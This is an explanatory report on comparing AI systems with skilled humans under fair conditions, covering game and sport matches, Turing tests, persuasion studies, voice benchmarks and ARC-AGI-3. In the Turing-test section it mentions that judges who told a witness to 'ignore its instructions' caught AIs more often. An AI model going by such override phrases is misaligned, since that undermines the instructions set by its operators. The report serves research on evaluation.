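It then improved quickly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of best-of-three matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | Women's 5th | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | Women's 13th | 100% |
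| Shiomi | Women's 32nd | 75% in February, 100% in March |
| Nagao | Women's 195th | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99th | 33% |
| Okano | Men's 179th | 100% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211th | 50% |
| Ono | Men's 296th | 0% |

Some of these rankings are old. Hirano reached fifth in 2017 but was 31st when she played Ace. Five of the nine sessions, which Sony calls internal assessments, also had no outside umpires. The wins over Kihara and Hirano are still strong results, since both were among the top 35 women in the world at the time.

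Sony's claim that Ace consistently outperforms professionals doesn't hold for the men, since Ace won more than half the time against only one of the four. Hirano thought that it could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men, whose harder hitting and better serves could break through its defence. The estimate for men seems generous, because Ace lost every match to a man whose best ranking was 296th, but there were too few matches to be sure.

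Sony AI (2026) says that Ace can "perceive, decide, and act faster than humans", and Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* calls the robot's perception superhuman. The upgraded version detects the ball in about 8.5 milliseconds, down from 10. Human players have to anticipate because they react too slowly to play without it. Ace also anticipates, because its developers added a reward for moving early to where it would meet the ball.

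Ace's arm is less exceptional than its vision. It hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but couldn't match their heaviest spin. Its choice of shots also looks simple. A single network can play nine kinds of stroke, combining three directions with three types of spin, and Ace switches among them during a match partly to stay unpredictable. Hirano found it hard to read because it moved early, stopped and then hit. She also couldn't exploit nervousness, as she does against people who are behind. Ace seems to succeed more by reaching the ball in time and returning it reliably than by planning points better.

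### A camera pointed at the screen

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a test that would remove most of these advantages. He said that Grok 5, an upcoming model from his company xAI, could beat T1, the reigning world champions at League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. Under his terms, as reported in International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with vision no sharper than 20/20, and would react and click no faster than a professional. T1 replied that they were ready. Their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that he believed people could still win.

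These terms make for a cleaner test than OpenAI Five's because Grok would have to find everything on the screen itself. It could overlook a small icon or misjudge a distance, and the time it spent interpreting the image would count against it. It would be much harder to attribute a win to fuller information or faster movements.

The terms don't cover every human limit. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a camera with 20/20 vision across the whole monitor would take in more than any player could. The limit on click speed doesn't limit accuracy. A fair version would sharpen only the part of the image Grok was "looking at" and add some error to its aim. The two sides would also have to agree on whether five copies of Grok could share information directly or would have to talk to each other as T1's players do.

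They had fixed no date by April 2026, and they don't appear to have played the match by December 2026.

### When opponents get another try

Even when the conditions are fair, an unfamiliar opponent has an advantage in a first match. Professionals prepare by studying recordings of the people they will face, and they adjust between games once they know what to expect. An AI whose training has stopped will keep repeating a mistake after an opponent finds it. One of the professionals who played AlphaStar in its first matches won the last game, on a live show, with a strategy that fooled it.

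OpenAI tested for weaknesses of this kind by letting the public play OpenAI Five online for four days after the win over OG. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. However, people often gave up when they were losing, or even before the game had properly begun, and 3,140 of the program's wins were games that the other team abandoned. Without those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, which is still a 99% win rate.

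Those 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so at least one team beat OpenAI Five more than once. Repeated wins could mean that a team had found a reliable plan, was very good, or had played many games. Most of the public would also lose to professionals, and four days gave people little time to develop and share a method. The result shows that OpenAI Five was hard for ordinary players to exploit, but it doesn't show that OG would have kept losing after a month's practice against it.

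AlphaStar's opponents had even less chance to adapt. It played under anonymous accounts, and when players identified it after 50 games in an earlier round, DeepMind stopped the test. Its final ratings rest on only 30 more games with each race after the earlier tests. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions didn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Anonymity made its rating more comparable with an unknown human player's, but it also kept opponents from preparing as they would for a well-known professional.

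None of Ace's professional opponents had played it before, except Shiomi in her second session. She did worse in that session, three weeks after her first, so she evidently hadn't found a weakness. Sony was also retraining Ace on shots from earlier matches, so it may have adapted to professionals faster than she adapted to it. But Kim already knew something about autonomous drones before his 2026 final, since *On Your Own* thanks him for his advice. His patient tactics depended on knowing that the drone would sometimes crash.

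A better test would let the human players study recordings of the AI's games and practise against it for several weeks. The AI would either stay unchanged throughout or be allowed to learn from the same practice games. The testers should report the first and last games separately. If the AI wins early and loses later, its early lead came partly from the players' unfamiliarity with it.

### Which wins remain with equal eyes and hands

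AlphaStar's rating is the most convincing of these results. With a restricted view and human-like limits on speed, AlphaStar played better than nearly everyone on a large server. On that evidence, it matched a talented human, though it received a list of units instead of a screen and had not beaten the world's best players.

OpenAI Five beat stronger opponents, but its win over OG combined judgement with a complete view of the game that no player has. It might also have won seeing only what a player sees on a screen, but nobody has run that match. Ace's wins show that a robot can now move and return a ball at a professional level, but they are weak evidence that it can outthink its opponents, because it sees the ball's spin better than any human can. Autonomous drones have kept up with champions even with most of their extra sensors removed. Their remaining strength is precise control, while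 Kim won by pacing himself and recovering from errors.

None of these AIs has beaten the world's best players at a live game while limited to the same view of the screen and moving no faster than human hands can. Grok would do that if it beat T1 on Musk's terms, and the win would be more convincing if T1 had first been able to practise against it.

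## Testing live conversation, debate and persuasion

Conversation doesn't require quick hands, and in a text chat both sides read the same words, so it avoids many of the problems of arranging a fair match in games and sport. In most text-chat experiments, the two sides take turns writing, and little except the time left changes while one side composes a message. That makes these chats closer to timed tasks than to spoken conversation, which is live.

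### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the human, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing also predicted that by around the year 2000, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often quote this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was not part of the test.

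Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, who took turns as judges and human witnesses. Each judge had five minutes to question both witnesses in two chat windows open at the same time. The median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side, and messages were limited to 300 characters. A judge therefore usually saw no more than about 200 words from each witness before deciding.

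Every language model received a basic prompt telling it to convince the judge that it was human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. Some models were also told to play a persona, a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human:

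| Machine witness | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate of 50% would mean the judges did no better than chance. With the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times in four. That was double its rate without the persona, which was little better than ELIZA's. The undergraduates were harder to fool, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life, but GPT-4.5 still fooled them most of the time.

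Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games that judges couldn't end early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages, but the extra time didn't help judges find the human. They picked GPT-5 with the persona instead in 59% of 150 games and LLaMa in 56% of 151, against 17% for ELIZA.

Passing the Turing test shows that a model can imitate an ordinary person by text for a few minutes well enough to fool another ordinary person, but it is weak evidence of how well the model thinks. Judges mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or tested reasoning in only 12% of games. One of the more reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something that any AI would know. Being brilliant would not help a human witness in this game and might hurt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models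 won by making mistakes as a person would.

Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that the model relies on simple tricks by arguing that each verdict compares it with a real person, so to reach 50% it has to seem more human than about half of those people. That is fair, although the people had no persona to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

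### Longer games and a stricter bet

Bergen also thought the models were better at acting human than at working out what acting human would take. A Finnish experiment from May 2026 suggests that this has changed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that the human players received and had it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the AI for the human and 3 were undecided.

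Slang misled judges most. Segersven and Henttonen describe a judge who asked what advice each witness would give their ten-year-old self. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other left out a comma and used the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". The judge wrongly took the second for the human because of its style.

The result is less firm than it sounds. The model passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with few judges. Of the 33 judges who decided, 17 were correct, which is consistent with a true accuracy of up to about two thirds. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, because each player was also answering someone else's. The AI's answers were about as long as the human's, so judges could not identify it by length. They also saw both answers at the same moment,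 so the experiment tested what the AI wrote but not whether it could reply as quickly as a person.

A much stricter test has been pending since 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the terms, under which three judges each interview four candidates by text for two hours apiece. The candidates are the computer and three people the judges don't know. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's longer games, that would be about 175 messages with each candidate instead of 22.

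A three-member committee oversees the test. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, on Kurzweil's website, each bettor or his representative takes one seat, and those two choose the third member. The result of a 15-minute test cannot settle the bet. In October 2025 the bet was still open, and forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the website Metaculus, gave a computer an 85% chance of passing in time.

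### Persuasion against champions and professionals

Persuasion is a better test for comparing an AI with a talented person, because persuading better than most people counts in the AI's favour. Earlier AI systems that faced professional debaters couldn't match them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, repeated the contest with recent models in 18,978 conversations. The conversations were all in text, which the paper's original title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), didn't specify.

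People first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then had a live text chat with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median chat took 14 minutes and six turns, with each turn being one message from each side. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all told to argue mainly by providing information.

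The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected" members of the public were roughly the top tenth in a tournament of 1,154 people. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

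| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the control group. The last row's lead comes from a separate analysis, in which the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. They then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The highest estimate for any one human persuader in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, while the AI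 averaged 13.9.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

In the last experiment, each person had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 7 pence more after a chat with one of 18 canvassers, so the AI was about three times as effective. A pound that the researchers have just handed over is easier to give away than one's own money. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

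### How much of the lead was out-working

The debaters took 95 seconds on average to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At the usual reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person needs about 74 seconds to read that, so the reader set the pace of the conversation.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed each of the AI's messages by about 92 seconds and adjusted its prompt every day until its messages averaged about as many words as the debaters' had. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. In a chat at human speed and length, the AI matched but did not outthink some of the world's best debaters.

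Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's usual lead to the number of factual claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, by nearly twice as much as it lowered their sense of being understood. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

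The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. The slowed AI used more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the debaters. This suggests the debaters got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or tailoring them more closely to the listener. The slowed AI also took 6.4 turns per conversation, compared with the debaters' 4.7, so it still wrote slightly more in total. However, its instructions favoured packing in information, which may be a poor strategy for 50-word messages, and a different prompt might have made it more persuasive.

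The rest of the AI's lead isn't only a matter of labour. Finding three dozen relevant claims also takes knowledge, and a debater might not produce them even with an hour for each reply. Nobody in the study had that long. Giving debaters an hour would show whether they lacked time or knowledge, whereas slowing the AI shows only that its lead depends on pace and length together. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run the donation experiment with a slowed AI, so its lead over the canvassers can't be split into parts in the same way.

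The chat rules also slowed the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had less chance to start their next response early, as people do in speech.

### Speaking and listening at once

The simplest voice systems listen until the speaker seems to have finished, then work out a reply and read it aloud. Engineers call this half-duplex, as with a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex system keeps listening while it talks, typically processing sound in slices of a fraction of a second, so it can stop when someone interrupts. It also has to recognise sounds that don't call for a stop, such as the listener's "mm-hm", which linguists call a backchannel.

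Deciding when a speaker has finished is hard. A system that waits for half a second of silence can never reply in less than half a second, and it will interrupt anyone who pauses for longer than that to think. A shorter wait allows faster replies but causes more interruptions. People mostly avoid the problem by predicting the end of a sentence from its meaning and intonation, which is how they keep the usual gap down to about 200 milliseconds.

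Researchers often measure turn-taking with Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded or synthetic speech to a system. As *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes, the first version checks whether the system waits during pauses, handles backchannels (short listener responses such as "mm-hm"), replies when the speaker finishes and copes with interruption. Version 1.5 plays speech while the system is talking, including background chatter and a third person talking to the user, and measures how quickly the system stops and how quickly it starts a new response.

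On this benchmark, a system in *D2* (2026) began its reply an average of 0.52 seconds after the speaker finished and responded to nearly every interruption in 0.40 seconds. But it stayed quiet in only 21% of the synthetic pauses and cut in on the rest. BayLing-Duplex, one of the systems compared with it, stayed quiet in 72% of the pauses but took 5.6 seconds to reply, which is probably long enough for a person on the telephone to ask whether it was still there.

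*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same conflict within a single design. When the researchers added a collection of real conversations to the training data, the system replied sooner but handled pauses worse. They suggest that the fast-paced talk taught it to react to silence, while the version trained without that collection waited for evidence that the sentence was complete.

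A voice system can react quickly to an interruption, because it can stop talking before it knows everything the other person wants. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a separate module that decides when the system should speak. When the researchers let the module act on the first sign of an interruption, instead of waiting until it was ready to respond, its success rate rose from 89% to 98% and its average decision time fell from 3.4 seconds to 1.3.

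These delays are still long by human standards. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems. The best one detected 84.5% of the moments when a speaker finished, typically after 368 milliseconds. That is longer than the usual gap between speakers, and the system had not yet produced an answer. It detected 94.5% of interruptions, typically after about a second.

A fast reply also leaves little time for reasoning, so a model must either answer almost at once or think while it listens or speaks. *TASTE2* (2026) reports a trade-off between delay and coherence, but most of the measurements concern timing. Full-Duplex-Bench rates the quality of answers only after interruptions, and mainly for relevance. VoiceBench includes spoken reasoning questions, and *D2* used it to compare a full-duplex system with the half-duplex one it was built from. That comparison doesn't measure how much worse either system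 performs when it speaks instead of writing. To measure that, testers would have to give the same model the same questions in speech and in writing, with equal time to answer.

These benchmarks are also limited by their use of recordings, because a recorded speaker can't lose patience, rephrase a question or exploit a weak answer. An AI could score well on them and still lose badly to a competent debater in a live debate.

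### Making a conversation test fair

Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message according to its length and that of the message before it, so that instant replies wouldn't reveal the machine. But a delay can also give a model time to think. At 100 tokens a second, a model could write about 9,500 tokens of reasoning in the 95 seconds that a debater took on average to reply. Using the delay this way is fair in a test of judgement, where both sides should have equal time, but not in a test of whether the model can keep up. Testers should report when the answer was ready as well as when the other person saw it.

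Testers should choose judges by how well they perform. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions did better, but few tried this, and those who did may have been shrewder anyway. Judges who had practised with feedback, and whose pay depended on being right, would be harder to fool. Insiders can help on particular subjects. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

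It makes sense to fix the number of exchanges as well as the minutes, because the Finnish judges got through so few questions in an hour. The judges should also face a weak program such as ELIZA in some games. If they can't tell it from the human, their failure to do so with a better model is little evidence of that model's ability.

The human control should work under the same conditions as the AI. If the AI gets a persona, some of the human witnesses should get one too, and if it can draft ahead or consult notes, they should be able to as well. In speech, testers can compare each reply with what a person did at the same point. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), for example, measures how much a system's delay differs from the human's in the same dialogue, so it counts replies that come too early as errors, as well as those that come too late.

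## Testing how fast an AI learns an unfamiliar task

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Ace each practised one game for far longer than most people ever could. Their wins show how well they had learned those games, but not how well they would do at an unfamiliar one.

People can often do an unfamiliar task with almost no practice. Someone who has used other coffee machines can often get coffee from a new one within a couple of minutes by pressing a few buttons and seeing which light comes on. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how well it performs a particular task. A fair test of this in an AI would compare it with a person in their first few minutes on the same task. If either has practised the task, the result partly measures the practice.

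An older field called general game playing also tries to rule out practice. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, a general game-playing program should be able to play any game once it receives the rules. Having the rules still makes this easier than the coffee machine task, which came without instructions.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built 135 small games that come with no instructions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, with no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. An AI player is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to finish by luck,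 and later levels add new rules and combine them with the old ones.

One of the games, code-named tu93, takes place in something like a maze. A newcomer might press each key once to see which shape moves, then bump into a few things to find the walls. If the level ends when they reach a certain spot, they have also learned the goal. The game has guards, so the player must find out what happens on meeting one, and patrols whose movements the player must predict. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played this game when it could write code. The model began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for patrols, and wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

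The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. If it finishes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An AI that takes 40 actions where people take 20 scores 25%, because the ratio is squared. Squaring penalises players that try everything until something works. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the median number of actions people need for a level, so a level finished just before that limit scores about 4%. Unfinished levels score nothing. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%.

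### Which people set the baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions or having seen it before. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. When ARC Prize says, as it often does, that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each game, not that most people could complete them all.

The baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was stricter: the number of actions taken by the second-best of the ten players. The April 2026 version therefore compares the AI with a typical successful newcomer instead of an unusually good one. Neither baseline comes from people chosen for their talent at puzzles.

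### From half a percent to nearly everything

The best score at release was 0.37%, or 0.50% after the April rescoring. The next few models did little better. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
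| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The December figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who also reports that the team Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so that score didn't depend on online access to a large company's model.

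With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It learned these games with less trial and error than a typical person who finished them. It is less clear whether it also beat the best newcomers, because the human baseline is a median. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

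### Whether the second harness does the thinking

The Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so the model keeps only what it writes in its notes. If it works something out but doesn't write it down, it has to work it out again. In one game, Astra wrote the instruction "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", its own shorthand for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms.

The Provider Adapter uses two features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. One preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. The other, compaction, condenses the older parts of a conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI had argued for both in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts GPT-5.6 Sol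 at 38.3% with them, against its official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title mentions only a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues against counting the higher score. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at full effort in the Standard harness. TNW concludes that the software around the model mattered more than the reasoning.

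But the adapter contains no information about the games, and everything it preserves or condenses comes from the model's own play. With reasoning effort at "none", there should be little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. A person in the test centre could remember why they had made their last move without writing it down. Astra's odd results in the Standard harness also suggest that memory was the obstacle, since it scored 35.2% with effort at "none" and only 17.5% at "low". A model that reasons a little in private may put less into the notes that are kept.

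Some harnesses do give the model a strategy. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a variant of one game and 0% on another game. Without it, the model scored 0% on both. The strategy evidently came largely from the people who built the harness, and it didn't carry over to the second game. According to The Decoder, Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

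By that criterion, the Provider Adapter's help counts as the model's own thinking, and 99.9% is the better figure to compare with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they play under the same conditions. On that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Much of the press coverage instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the Provider Adapter.

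### How unfamiliar the games still are

Keeping most of the games private stops developers from training on them directly, but a developer could still have a model invent thousands of puzzle games in the same style, solve them and learn from the solutions. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make a large jump on ARC-AGI-3 after Anthropic could have seen the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that jump with the model's much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the model before it. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. ARC Prize instead credits the jump to stronger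 reasoning.

Human players have also played many puzzle games before, so it is fair for an AI to have some experience with the genre. But that experience limits what the score can show, because an AI that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles may learn a new one quickly and still be slow to learn a different kind of task, such as calming an angry customer.

Part of the early gap may also have come from the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games without the pictures. In those versions, people no longer had the efficiency advantage they had in the original games.

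### The games wait for the player

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions a player needs, not how quickly the player thinks. Nothing changes between turns, so the patrols in the game tu93 don't move until the player does. An AI can think for an hour before acting without hurting its score. ARC Prize designed the benchmark this way to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

Success in games that wait for the player's move may be a poor predictor of success in games that run in real time. *VISTA* (2026) describes tests of a harness of the same name on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are easier than the private ones. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness reached a perfect score on those games. *AutoPILOT* also reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, run with VISTA on 120 browser games, won 56.1% of the time with the clock paused and 38.3% with it running. In the 40 games that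 punish a player for standing still, its success rate fell from 56.7% to 16.7% when the clock was running. The two tests used different models, but VISTA's tools for remembering and inspecting images didn't stop delays from ruining play, as they also do in familiar games.

Zhao and colleagues' own harness did better on the live clock by letting the model write short programs to play for it. In the punishing games, the model won 11.7% of the time without a restart and 54.2% with up to 20 restarts. Some of this rise may be learning, since the model could revise its program after a loss. But repeated tries could also explain it, because 21 independent attempts with an 11.7% chance each would succeed at least once 93% of the time.

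### New games beside human players

For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model build simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games. Players received a description of each game. Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes each. Seven AI models also played, but the game paused after every second so that they could choose their next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people did. The models did about as badly at puzzles and other games that need little quick coordination as they did at the rest, so slow reactions can't explain most of the gap. However, the models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out before the sharp rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, and newer ones would probably do much better.

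Aggarwal and Welleck came closer to a live test of learning with their hundred AI-built games. Players knew the task, but in about half the games they had to work out how unfamiliar controls behaved. One of the two researchers tried 20 games he hadn't seen before and solved nine (45%), in 2.2 minutes each on average. On all hundred games, Astra solved 9% at normal speed, 17% at a quarter speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 75% with the clock paused. So the games had to run about 16 times slower for Astra to do as well as this one person. That estimate is very rough, since nine out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate from 23% to 68%. He also knew what kind of games the project produced, though he had no measured talent for them.

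Aggarwal and Welleck also measured how much not knowing the rules hurt performance. They gave a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, a rulebook for the games with unfamiliar controls, and its live success rate rose from 11.3% to 16.2%. Having to discover the rules accounted for some of its failures, but most remained even with the rulebook.

The most favourable real-time result for AI is on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that an expert scored 82.6 and 77.1 on the benchmark's two measures, and a novice scored 64.1 and 55.3. Using Zhao and colleagues' harness, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 80% of the tasks in real time, close to the expert's level. The human and AI results come from separate studies, which may have allowed different amounts of time or numbers of retries. The AI was also given a description of each game and its controls,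 so the result is stronger evidence that it can play in real time than that it can work out how an unfamiliar game works.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine unseen games, hidden rules, a live clock and a group of talented people.

| Test | Games | Rules | Clock | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | New | Hidden, including the goal | Waits for the player | Ten newcomers per game |
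| AI GameStore | Adapted from popular games | Described | Pauses every second for the AI | 106 volunteers |
| Aggarwal and Welleck's games | New | Goal given, some controls unexplained | Live, slowed or paused | One researcher, on 20 games |
| Zhao and colleagues' games | From public websites | Described | Live or paused | None |

### A test that combines them

Designers could start with games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and run them in real time, so that the patrols in the game tu93, for example, keep walking while the player works out what they are. They should write the games after the AI's developers have finalized the model and harness, and vary them enough that practice on one genre doesn't help with all of them. It's fair for the harness to preserve the model's memory, since a person's brain does the same. If the harness also lets the model write programs, the designers should report those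 results separately.

The human players should be unusually quick at learning new games. A preliminary round with different games could select the top few percent of a large group. Both sides would see the same screen, have limits on reaction speed and aim, and get perhaps ten minutes with each game, including restarts. The main result would be the time from first seeing a game to first winning it. Testers would also report the number of failed attempts and the number of actions, since an AI could win quickly by trying hundreds of things a minute.

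Each side should also play some games at reduced speed, to measure how much delay hurts performance, and others with the rules explained beforehand. Each condition needs different games, because a game is unfamiliar only the first time someone plays it. If the AI catches up only when it knows the rules, it can play well enough but is slow to work out the rules for itself.

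## Putting the milestones in order and dating them

Nobody has yet run a test that combines unfamiliar games, a live clock and talented players. Forecasters have to define what counts as passing such a test before they can estimate when an AI might do it. Most of them forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Only some definitions of AGI include speed.

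### Ranking an AI by how long the human gets

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. These are some of his examples:

| Time the expert gets | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures |
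| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, blurring part of a photo on a computer |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, becoming good at a new game |
| 1 month | Founding a company, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo chose experts because most people have so little practice at most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. He extends the scale to groups by defining a (t,n)-AGI as an AI that beats any $n$ people working together for time $t$. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

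He expected AI to progress from short tasks to longer ones because staying coherent over a long task is hard even for people. Long tasks also take a model further from its training data, and training on them takes more computing and time. In 2023 he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs.

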